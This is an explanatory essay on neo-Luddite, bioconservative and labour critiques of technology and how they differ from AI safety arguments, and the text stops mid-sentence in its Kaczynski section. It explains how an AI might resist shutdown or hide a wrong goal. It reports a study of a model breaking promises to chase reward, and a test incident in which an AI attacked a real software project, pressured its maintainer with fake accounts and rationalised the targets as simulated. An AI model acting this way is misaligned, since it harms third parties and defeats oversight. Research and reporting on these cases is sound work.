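# Neo-Luddite and anti-transhumanist critiques of technology, and how they differ from AI safety concerns

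## What neo-Luddites, transhumanists and AI safety researchers believe

Neo-Luddism is opposition to many modern technologies, from the late twentieth century to the present. It is named after the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1817. Anti-transhumanism is a related but narrower criticism of the project of improving or replacing human beings by technical means. Both now target artificial intelligence. AI safety researchers, who work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also worry about AI, but they disagree with these critics on basic matters. Many of them are enthusiastic about technology in general, and some of the field's founders were transhumanists. They worry that a very capable system may not do what people intend, and that people may then be unable to correct it. A neo-Luddite may object to the same system even if they expect it to work perfectly.

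### The critics and the people they oppose

Neo-Luddites have no leader and no common programme. Some give up particular devices at home, others protest, and a few have turned to sabotage or violence, which the movement's best-known writers reject. They typically argue that new technology cannot repair the damage done by older technology without creating further and perhaps worse problems. They therefore want makers to show that a technology is safe before anyone adopts it. This is a strict form of the precautionary principle, the rule that possible serious harm justifies restraint even without proof. They also count as harm some things that a safety inspector would not, such as the loss of a trade, the shrinking of a village or growing indifference to nature.

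Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and limited intelligence. Transhumanists typically claim that ageing is a medical problem, and that anyone who wants two hundred healthy years should be free to have them. Posthumanism is a family of views that deny humans a central place. Some academic posthumanists only question the sharp line between people, animals and machines. Radical posthumanists expect humanity to merge with machines or give way to them, and might say that intelligent machines would be our rightful heirs, so it would be no tragedy if they took over. Most transhumanists want a better future for human beings and would call a machine takeover a disaster.

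Bioconservatism is opposition, on secular or religious grounds, to using technology to change human nature. One representative claim is that parents who choose their child's genes treat the child as a product, which is wrong even if the child turns out healthier. Because vaccines, heart surgery and tractors don't change human nature, a bioconservative can welcome all three, though many neo-Luddites would have doubts about tractors.

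The critics differ in their politics. Those on the secular left ask who owns the machines and who loses their livelihood to them. Environmentalists object to the harm industry does to land and water. Amish and Mennonite communities limit technology to protect their communal life, and critics on the religious right often object that human nature comes from God and people should not alter it.

### The safety argument, step by step

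AI safety includes both policy work and research, and the research part is called "technical AI safety". Its central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI ethics is another field that studies the social effects of AI. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the difference as one of emphasis. AI ethicists mostly study harms from present systems, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost privacy, while AI safety researchers concentrate on systems powerful enough to compete with humanity for control.

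The argument for taking that possibility seriously begins with how developers make these systems. Programmers write the instructions in a conventional program themselves. For a large AI model, developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, so nobody can find a line of code in the finished model that sets its goal. "Goal" here means whatever the system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and does not imply that the system has feelings.

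Training can reward only what someone can measure. Developers may want honest, useful computer code, but they have to rely on a grader, an automated process that scores outputs, for example by running tests on the code. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A program can pass the tests by solving the problem, but sometimes it can also pass by tampering with the tests.

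A system may therefore learn a goal other than the intended one. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Similarly, a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both systems looked correct in training because the wrong rule gave the same answers as the right one, so more training of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

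Many different goals give a system a reason to resist correction, which is the step in the argument that outsiders find hardest to accept. Häggström explains it with a framework he credits to Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which distinguishes final goals, pursued for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to them. A system is more likely to achieve almost any final goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged and gains resources. So even without malice or fear of death, a system with a mistaken goal and enough understanding of its situation would have grounds to avoid being switched off, or to hide the mistake until nobody could do anything about it.

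The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued, roughly, that a truly intelligent machine would see that its goal was wrong. Häggström answers that they conflate facts and values, since a system could know that people condemn what it does and have no goal to which that knowledge is relevant. His answer shows that a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one, and Häggström himself grants that the framework is not as firmly established as a mathematical theorem. Much of the dispute among specialists is about whether training gives systems goals stable and far-reaching enough for the reasoning to apply.

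Wrong goals become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. Developers can catch and retrain a weak system with a wrong goal, but they might not manage this with a superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Häggström sees no reason to think superintelligence is impossible, since evolution reached human intelligence by a crude search and is unlikely to have hit the maximum. The system would not need robots if it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. It could therefore pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This conclusion depends on every step, so someone who thinks that developers will notice wrong goals in time, or that capability will level off, can accept the rest of the argument without accepting the conclusion.

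### Two findings from 2026

For years the evidence for the step about wrongly learned goals came from toy cases like the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for such goals in a large commercial model. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes the grader will reward. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two because they usually lead to the same behaviour.

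So the researchers drove them apart. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents: news articles, memos, textbooks. In one copy's documents the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy got the reverse. If a model follows its developers, the first copy should be the more honest one. If it follows the grader, the first copy should be the less honest. The measure is a subtraction:

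gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (rate when the preferences are swapped)

A large positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader. The documents needed to describe a second party too, because a model that read only about the grader might have concluded that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers then could not have told whether the model was obeying the grader or serving the user.

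They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different stages of training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. Further reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed would be rewarded. An examiner who tested the late checkpoint only with the documents about rewarding honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time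 and might have called it trustworthy.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. However, the o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they are not the product that customers used, and the tests covered a narrow range of tasks, mostly programming. The finding supports the claim that training can instil the wrong goal, but it provides little evidence about resistance to correction.

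The other case was a problem because it happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, a standard exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model's worst actions, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), were submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

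AISI's researchers replayed the scenario to test whether the model had simply mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attack did not fall. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, add that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Honest confusion would also produce errors in both directions, but the model gave bad reasons for thinking that real targets were simulated and never, The Indian Express reports, bad reasons for thinking that they were real.

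Both the model's behaviour and the way the test was run contributed to the attack. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure in this and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. He is right about the test, but better supervision would only have stopped the attack sooner, without changing what the model tried to do. It might also have worked less well than he hopes. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the conduct at once, but conceded that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look harmless.

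The conduct does not come automatically with capability, either. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from shortly before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13%. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in models from other companies. All of the evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, and the model's written reasoning cannot be used to establish what caused its actions. Still, the model pursued its assigned task past the limits of that task and produced excuses for doing so, which is close to what the safety argument predicts. It did not try to avoid being switched off, and the part of the argument that predicts such attempts still rests mainly on theory.

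### Research and campaigns to pause

People who accept the safety argument disagree about what to do. Technical researchers look for ways to train systems that reliably behave as intended, detect those that don't, and keep both under control. Many of them work inside the leading AI companies and argue that they need capable models to study the problem. Campaigners for a pause want developers to stop building more powerful systems, whether for a generation, indefinitely, or until the systems meet set safety standards. Häggström observed in 2024 that support for slowing down was growing among safety researchers, because nobody had presented a convincing plan for alignment and the time left to find one seemed to be shrinking.

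An indefinite pause on AI development comes close to relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology or a field of knowledge. A safety campaigner and a neo-Luddite can sign the same petition for such a pause, but they would disagree about whether to end it if alignment were solved.

### Five questions to put to an objection

People with opposite views can ask for the same law, so the law someone asks for is not enough to identify their kind of objection. Asking five questions is a better way to identify it.

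1. What is the harm? "AI is dangerous" may refer to lost wages, loneliness, an offence against God or human extinction.
2. Would the harm remain if the AI did exactly what was intended? If it would not, the objection is about alignment. If it would, better engineering cannot answer it. The question needs one refinement: an obedient system in the hands of a criminal also does harm, and many safety researchers work on misuse as well.
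3. What does the critic blame? It may be a flaw in training, a greedy company, capitalism, or technology as such. Some critics believe in the autonomy of technology, the claim that technology develops by its own logic, which people and governments cannot steer.
4. What remedy does the critic ask for? Testing, regulation, a pause, a ban and personal refusal are very different requests.
5. What evidence would end the objection? For some critics none would. Psychologists speak of consequence insensitivity when a person opposes something whatever its costs and benefits turn out to be. This need not be irrational: most people oppose the sale of children in just this way, and no study of the benefits would move them.

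A hypothetical AI companion for old people who live alone talks with its owner, remembers her grandchildren's names, notices when she misses a pill and calls the doctor. It is perfectly reliable. It never lies to her or nudges her to spend money, and it switches off when she tells it to.

A neo-Luddite would expect family and neighbours to visit the companion's owner less, because the machine has made their visits seem unnecessary, and would expect paid carers to lose work. Reliability makes this worse, since the owner would soon stop using a bad companion and her daughter would start visiting again. The neo-Luddite blames an economy that treats care as a cost, and wants the money spent on people instead. The critic would have to reconsider at least part of this objection if owners of the companion had as many visitors after five years as other people of their age.

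A religious bioconservative might instead see harm in the imitation of love by something that cannot love. That harm, too, would remain even if the product were perfectly reliable and a study showed that its owners were happier, and the remedy, on this view, is to refuse the product. A transhumanist would probably see no harm and would rather the company worked on a cure for old age.

The safety researcher has the least to say about the companion as described, because the description assumes that it is reliable. In real life, the researcher would ask how the company knew this. If the evidence was that old people rated the companion highly in a trial, those ratings wouldn't show whether it served its owner or had only learned to earn high ratings. The researcher would ask for tests that separate the two, monitoring after the sale and a way to withdraw the product, and would drop the objection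 if the companion passed.

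## The Luddites, the 1990 neo-Luddite manifesto and the revival of the name

The Luddites were textile workers who took parts from machines before they began breaking them. In February and early March 1811, framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, entered workshops in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold, removed the jack-wires from the frames and left them in local churches. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes the wires as hostages. To get them back, employers had to pay fair prices for the work, hire men who had served an apprenticeship, pay in cash instead of goods, and stop using large frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wider cloth.

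The employers did not agree. On 11 March a crowd of knitters complained to the hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade, in Nottingham market place. Magistrates dispersed them, and that night some of them broke about 60 frames at Arnold. Wages had just fallen, food prices had risen sharply, and legal routes had mostly failed. In 1809 Parliament had repealed the ban on hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades. It did almost nothing about the petitions that followed, one of which supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures.

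The attacks that autumn were selective. On 10 November a group broke into the house of a hosier called Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker died of a gunshot. The others destroyed the furniture and every wide frame but left the standard frames alone.

Nottingham officials and leading hosiers raised £2,000 to reward informers against the Luddites, and an emergency act increased the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. According to the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) in *The machine breakers*, the government sent 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, far more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808.

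By early 1812 the attacks had moved north. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, destroyed the shearing frames that did the same job. Soldiers drove them off at Rawfolds mill in April, and two Luddites died. The croppers then murdered the owner of another mill, William Horsfall, and began raiding houses for arms. In Lancashire and Cheshire the targets were power looms, and machine-breaking was mixed with food riots and radical politics. Repression ended the organised attacks, though scattered ones continued for some years.

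The movement's leader, "General Ludd", was a fiction. Griffin traces the name to a Ned Lud who broke frames in Leicester in 1779, but Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, says in NPR's *Get with the times* that there is no evidence such a man existed.

### Did they oppose machines?

Hobsbawm called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", rejecting the idea that the Luddites lashed out blindly at progress. The tactic suited knitters, he explained, because they worked in scattered villages without a strike fund, and most rented their frames from the firms that employed them. If they stopped work, the firm could find someone else to work the same frames, but nobody could work a broken one. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham wrote that destroying frames was perhaps the most effective way for workers to coerce such firms.

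Some workers did attack machines for replacing labour, but Hobsbawm found that even they were selective. Between 1778 and 1780, Lancashire rioters spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were useful only in factories. Printers accepted power presses and miners accepted blasting, since neither made them worse off. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), saw Luddism as a response to a government that withdrew old legal protections and imposed a free market on people who did not want one. Binfield's study of the threatening letters supports this view, because the writers appealed to custom and community and wanted the old social order back.

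This case is very strong for Nottinghamshire. Stocking frames had been in use for about two centuries, so the knitters cannot have been objecting to a new invention, and the men at Bulwell separated the frames they hated from those they could accept. The case is weaker for Yorkshire. A shearing frame did the cropper's whole job, and it is hard to think of terms on which croppers as a trade could have welcomed it. For workers whom a machine is meant to replace, opposing its use is much the same as opposing the machine itself.

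Wide frames let hosiers replace men with women at lower wages. Admirers of the Luddites tend to omit that, by late November 1811, the Luddites were also breaking some standard frames because women worked them.

William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the day, told the Luddites in 1816 that they were mistaken about machinery in general. He argued that employers who saved on wages would spend the money on labour elsewhere, and that the country would produce more. He may well have been right about the country, but that didn't help a fifty-year-old cropper whose skill nobody would pay for. Hobsbawm notes that the economist David Ricardo thought the workers' hostility was well founded.

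Machine-breaking was sometimes effective. Hobsbawm grants that it could not have stopped industrial capitalism, but attacks by Wiltshire cloth-workers in 1802 delayed the machines there for years. The farm labourers who wrecked threshing machines in 1830 had more lasting success. They soon lost the wage rises they had won, but the machines did not return on anything like the old scale.

### Glendinning's manifesto

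"Luddite" survived mainly as an insult until March 1990, when the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* in the magazine Utne Reader. According to Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites*, she wanted to give legitimacy to people uneasy about modern technology and to prepare for a fuller statement of their aims. Her examples of the new Luddite spirit included Berkeley students who smashed television sets as "therapy" and a Los Angeles businesswoman who attacked a military computer with a crowbar.

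The first of her three principles is that neo-Luddites oppose kinds of technology that destroy lives and communities or that come from a worldview devoted to rationality, possessions and technical progress. They do not oppose technology itself, which she considered part of human creativity. The second is that all technologies are political. The third is that personal convenience is a bad test of a technology. Someone who says they couldn't live without their word processor leaves out the workers poisoned in electronics plants and the companies whose power grows with their databases.

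The second principle contains most of the argument. Glendinning follows the historian Lewis Mumford in defining technology to include the methods and organisations a machine needs, as well as the machine itself. She argues that whoever pays for a technology shapes it to suit themselves, usually for profit, easy distribution or war. She therefore agrees with the critic Jerry Mander that technologies are not neutral tools whose effects depend on the user. On this view, television entertains families but is built to give corporations an audience, and well-meant programmes won't change that.

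Her other example, the Dalkon Shield, is less convincing. This contraceptive device made large profits and, she writes, injured hundreds of thousands of women. A better-tested device could have given women the same benefit without the injuries, so the case supports stricter testing more than it supports the claim that a technology's politics are fixed in its design. Designers do serve someone's interests, but that doesn't mean nobody can use their product for another purpose.

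Glendinning then named the technologies that she wanted dismantled:

- nuclear technologies
- chemical technologies
- genetic engineering
- television
- electromagnetic technologies, because of their radiation
- computers, which she said cause disease, centralise political power and remove people from direct experience of life.

The list is formally consistent with her claim not to be against technology, because she also named technologies that she favoured, such as local solar, wind and water power, organic farming and methods of resolving conflict. She wanted the people who use a technology to create it, at a scale they can understand. But the categories she wanted to dismantle are very broad. She objected to chemical technologies partly because they create synthetic substances, and on a literal reading that objection would rule out most modern medicines, as well as materials that a modern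 solar panel needs.

Glendinning also judges machines differently from the men at Bulwell. They judged each frame by its effect on their trade, and a hosier who changed his practices could have kept his frames. She condemns whole categories of technology, and if a computer's purpose is part of its design, changing its owner or use would not make it acceptable. She is therefore "not anti-technology" in the sense that she wants other technologies, but not in the sense historians mean when they say it of the Nottinghamshire Luddites.

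Critics often point out that neo-Luddites use the things they denounce. Glendinning (2012), in *technology is political*, republished an adapted text on a blog whose subtitle includes the admission "mired in irony". The historian Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, admitted that he enjoyed films and electricity and wrote on a word processor, but thought a neo-Luddite could make such compromises. The charge of hypocrisy is weak anyway, since people who voted against a motorway may still have to drive on it.

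### Sale's bet with Kelly

Glendinning warned of "the destruction of all life" but gave no date. Kirkpatrick Sale, an environmental writer known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer, predicted that industrial civilisation would collapse within 25 years. He made the prediction in a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly, an editor of the technology magazine Wired, who offered to bet $1,000 against it. William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the cheques. Sale shared many views with the bomber Theodore Kaczynski but, as Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* recounts, thought his essay was poorly argued.

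Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, reprints the three tests that Sale proposed:

1. An economic collapse would make the dollar, the yen and the German mark worthless, with disruption many times worse than in the Depression of 1930.
2. The poor would rise in rebellion within rich societies, and poor nations would rise against rich ones.
3. Environmental disasters would strike on a large scale. Australia, for example, might become unlivable because of the hole in the ozone layer, and Africa south of the Sahara because of new diseases.

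Kelly summed this up as a convergence of the three disasters and bet that the world in 2020 would be "not even close" to it.

Patrick ruled on 31 December 2020. He gave the economic round to Kelly without much hesitation, since the main currencies were sound and the Dow Jones index had recently reached 30,000. He gave the environmental round to Sale because of the fires, floods and hurricanes of the warmest year on record. He called war between rich and poor a toss-up, with an edge to Sale. Patrick described the overall result as "a squeaker", but Kelly won because the wording of the bet required all three disasters together.

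Sale had already objected, in a book reviewed in BookTrib's *The Collapse of 2020 by Kirkpatrick Sale* (2020), that all three collapses had begun and that only wishful thinking kept people from seeing it. Kelly replied that this might be so, but that it was a different bet. He was right, because a forecast that a collapse will begin cannot fail if almost any bad year can count as the beginning.

Patrick was lenient with Sale. He scored the environmental round by asking whether the world was at least close to disaster. By Sale's own examples it was not, because millions of people still lived in Australia and people still lived in Africa. Kelly conceded that the environmental forecast was half true, but in hindsight he thought "close" was a poor word to use in a bet.

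Even so, the bet is a better test than most predictions of doom get, because Sale named events and a year and let someone else judge. He lost on his forecast of collapse, which is only one part of neo-Luddism. The dollar's holding its value, for example, is no reason to stop believing that television keeps villagers from talking to each other.

Kelly thought Sale had misjudged people's capacity to deal with problems more than the problems themselves. His best example was Covid-19, against which scientists produced remedies in under a year. That answer works when people can see a harm and then respond to it. The safety argument about superintelligence is that people may not get the chance to respond, so Kelly's win does little to answer it. Kelly offered Sale a second bet, of $2,000 on the world of 2045, which Sale did not take.

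### The labour reading of AI

The people who have revived the name in the 2020s mostly leave out the forecast of collapse and the list of things to dismantle. The best known is Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites. He told NPR that the real Luddites opposed "technology being used to exploit people". In his account, skilled clothmakers had organised their own days, and they hated the machinery far less than the way owners used it as a reason to cut pay, lower quality and hire people without training.

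Merchant thinks business interests have used the word as a smear from the start, and they still do. NPR quotes the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg, who called the prediction that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea". In Salon, Andi Zeisler noted that even Senator Chris Murphy, while urging graduates to resist the cult of efficiency, hurried to add that he was no Luddite. Students who started "Luddite clubs" to get away from their phones are more comfortable with the name.

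Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) draws policy proposals from Merchant's history. It focuses on who decides what AI is used for and who bears the consequences. It calls current proposals for safety protocols and risk assessments necessary, but says they miss the core issue of power. It wants governments to regulate how employers deploy AI, with clear rules on where a firm may monitor its staff or replace a human decision-maker, and strong protection for workers in the most affected industries. The essay is more definite about who should have a say than about what they should decide when a machine really is cheaper and better, so it leaves the problem the croppers faced unsolved.

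### Data centres on the ballot

The largest revolt of 2026 was over data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run. On 3 November voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on them. Voters sided against the industry in 40, by CNBC's count, summarised in UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*. Ohio had 21 of the 41. Most such measures came from residents rather than officials. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that citizens' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures on his list in September.

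According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), many of the winning measures apply only to sites above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts of power, or only for a limited period such as 180 days. Nine of the measures on Byrne's list were advisory. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the scope of the winning measures by describing them as bans on construction or halts to all planned facilities.

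The opponents' stated reasons are mostly local. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists demand for water and electricity, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. An organiser in northern Florida told Capital B that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door he knocked on. Capital B also describes the votes as part of a longer struggle against environmental racism, because companies are more likely to put data centres in communities of colour. It traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. These groups want cleaner air and a say in whether anyone builds a data centre at all.

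One investment analyst read the results as a referendum on AI. An NBC exit poll offers some support, since 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* also mentions a Wisconsin poll in which voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

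The exceptions suggest that many people are arguing about the terms of a project, and the knitters of Arnold had wanted better terms too. In Harwood, North Dakota, about three-quarters of some 430 voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026) reports that the mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure, and that a councilman feared the developer would take its tax payments elsewhere. On 1 December about 65% of voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre already under construction. In the Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026), Debra Hobbs, who had helped to force the vote, said that the town was still giving away far too much and that people should have thought about renegotiating.

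Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same tracker's second-quarter total as 45 projects worth $68 billion. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at about $156 billion.

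Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports a far smaller effect, with more than 300 local bans delaying only three developments. Those total 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Both accounts could be right, because a developer may give up or wait before a town has passed any ban, and "blocked or delayed" covers cancelled projects as well as those that lose a few months. The dollar totals give a fair idea of how much opponents are contesting but don't reliably show how much they have prevented.

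### A reliable AI and the five questions

Merchant and the Brookings writers see the harm as the loss of wages and of control over one's work, while for people who live near a data centre it is higher bills, noise and pollution.

None of this depends on AI misbehaving. A data centre draws the same power whether the model it runs is honest or deceitful, and a reliable model may well be worse for workers. Suppose an insurance office with ten claims handlers buys an AI that makes a serious mistake in one claim out of fifty. The office has to keep some of the ten to check the results, and they can still bargain. If better alignment eliminated the mistakes, the office could dismiss all ten. Cobbett's answer, that the savings will employ people elsewhere, assumes that people can do other work better than machines, and a superintelligence would leave very little such work.

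The labour critics blame owners and the governments that back them, while Glendinning blames a worldview. The labour critics therefore want workplace rules and local votes, whereas Glendinning wants to dismantle whole industries. A contract that gave workers a share of the gains and a veto over monitoring would satisfy much of the labour complaint, and Hobbs might have accepted a smaller tax break for the developer. Glendinning asks for a new worldview, so a good safety record for one machine, or even for computers in general, would not be enough.

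Labour critics and many AI safety researchers agree that developers should not be the only judges of their own products, but they want outsiders to look for different things. A safety examiner would approve a thoroughly tested model even if it put a whole office out of work, while a union might approve a powerful model that nobody knows how to control if its members owned it.

### Is talk of superintelligence marketing?

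They openly disagree about superintelligence. Some labour critics regard talk of it as advertising, because a company that warns of its product's dangerous power is also telling investors that the product is powerful. They add that the warnings distract from current harms. The Brookings writers similarly tell journalists to stop repeating corporate stories about the "inevitability" of AI, and they describe the promised productivity growth as so far unfounded.

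The claim that such talk helps the companies is plausible, but it does not show that the talk is false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug is strong, and the drug may still be strong.

On the second claim, events in 2026 have counted against the view that AI's abilities are mostly hype. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, concedes this even though he sides with the Luddites, which gives the concession more weight. He is an astrophysicist who accuses AI companies of seizing the common property of science, and he sees plenty of hype and some deception in the industry. But he says it is "no longer tenable" to call all of it smoke and mirrors, because AI now makes possible some technical projects that were unthinkable before. Warnings about AI also come from people with nothing to sell. A government institute published the account of Claude Mythos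 5 attacking a real software project in July, and a company would be unlikely to choose that story to advertise its product.

This does not prove that superintelligence is near, and a company's own dates for it deserve the same suspicion as any seller's forecast. The word "inevitable" deserves more suspicion, since towns have been refusing data centres all year.

The labour complaint does not depend on AI being either a fraud or brilliant. Knitters hated cut-ups because they were shoddy and sold anyway, and an employer can use a mediocre chatbot to hold down wages in the same way. Dismissing AI as hype may even hurt workers. Hobsbawm observed that employers usually brought in new machines when trade was good and opposition was weak. By the time work ran short, other people were running the machines, and the original workers had missed their chance to bargain.

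## Theodore Kaczynski's argument that technology cannot be reformed

Labour critics of AI assume that people can bargain over a machine by refusing it, limiting its use or taking a share of the profits. The French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul thought they mostly could not. His book *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, is the classic statement of the view that technology is autonomous.

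Ellul wrote about "technique", his word for any rationally developed method that is the most efficient available at the time, such as an assembly line, a filing system or an athlete's training plan. His main argument is that once someone has measured two methods and found one more efficient, there is nothing left to decide. A manager who keeps to a slower method will have to justify it to the owners, who will have to justify it to their bank. Ellul said that if surgeons become able to perform an operation that was impossible before, nobody really chooses whether such operations should exist.

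Adopting one technique also leads to adopting others. Ellul's example is the police, who cannot be sure of catching every criminal unless they also watch everyone else. For that they need files, clerks and a way of sharing the files. This surveillance can develop even if every officer is kind and no minister wants a police state.

Efficiency is a ratio, and somebody has to decide what to measure. The wide frames of 1811 were efficient if a hosier counted stockings per shilling, but much less so if he counted how long the stockings lasted. Ellul underrated the importance of this choice. His best reply would be that competition tends to force the same choice on everyone, since a hosier who cared about durability would lose customers to one who cared about price.

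Ellul was not a complete fatalist. In a foreword to the American edition, he said that events would go as he described if people gave up responsibility for their values, so they could still refuse. The writer Paul Kingsnorth, who refuses to use AI, owes a good deal to Ellul. So did Theodore Kaczynski, who kept Ellul's analysis but dropped the idea that people could still change the outcome.

### The manifesto and its author

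Kaczynski was an American mathematician who gave up a post at Berkeley and later lived in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995, his 16 bombings killed three people and injured 23. The dead were computer shop owner Hugh Scrutton, advertising executive Thomas Mosser, and California Forestry Association president Gilbert Murray, who died on 24 April 1995. Less than two months later, as Poynter (2015) recounts, Kaczynski sent an essay to The Washington Post and The New York Times and threatened to kill again unless they published it.

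The Washington Post printed Kaczynski's essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995, on the recommendation of the Attorney General and the director of the FBI. The essay is about 35,000 words long, and he signed it "FC", as if a group had written it. He had murdered three people to get it read. His brother and sister-in-law recognised his writing style, and the FBI arrested him in 1996. He died in 2023 while serving a life sentence.

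The political theorist Sean Fleming, who studied Kaczynski's archived papers, traced his argument mainly to Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski had not yet read Lewis Mumford, whose work Chellis Glendinning relied on for her neo-Luddite manifesto.

### The argument in seven steps

Kaczynski numbered his paragraphs but did not set out his case as premises and a conclusion. It comes to roughly this:

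1. People need goals that take effort, and they need to reach some of them largely under their own direction.
2. Most people in industrial society cannot do this. They get food and shelter in return for little more than obedience, and they have no control over much else that matters to them, such as the safety of a nuclear plant.
3. A technologically advanced society cannot work without close regulation of behaviour, whoever governs it.
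4. Technologies depend on one another, so nobody can keep the good ones and discard the bad ones.
5. Each new technology looks worth having by itself, but many become impossible to do without, so people lose their freedom through a series of sensible decisions.
6. A small reform cannot stop such a strong trend, and nobody can predict or control the results of a large one.
7. Therefore nobody can reform industrial society in favour of freedom. Anyone who wants freedom should want the whole system to collapse, and soon, because a later collapse would do more damage.

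Kaczynski called the need for self-directed effort the "power process" and supported the idea with examples. He argued that aristocrats who get everything without trying tend to become bored and demoralised, and that Emperor Hirohito avoided this by taking up marine biology, in which he became distinguished. Kaczynski called this a "surrogate activity", a goal adopted merely to have something to work towards, and he thought most science, art and career-building were surrogate activities too. His test is to imagine that the person had to spend most of their time and skill on getting food and shelter in varied and interesting ways. If they would not then seriously miss the activity, it is a surrogate.

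The test proves very little. A hunter who never learned to read would not feel deprived of novels, but that is no reason to think a novelist writes as a substitute for hunting.

Kaczynski considered other explanations for modern unhappiness, such as crowding, rapid change and the breakdown of communities. He replied that settlers on the American frontier were optimistic even though they lived with rapid change and often miles from any neighbour. He argued that the settlers made the changes themselves, while modern people have change imposed on them. The best support for this is the experience of Native Americans, whom he left out of the comparison and on whom the settlers imposed change with terrible results. But the settlers did so with ploughs and rifles, so imposed change apparently does harm at any level of technology. The obvious remedy would be a reform that gives people a say in the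 changes that affect them.

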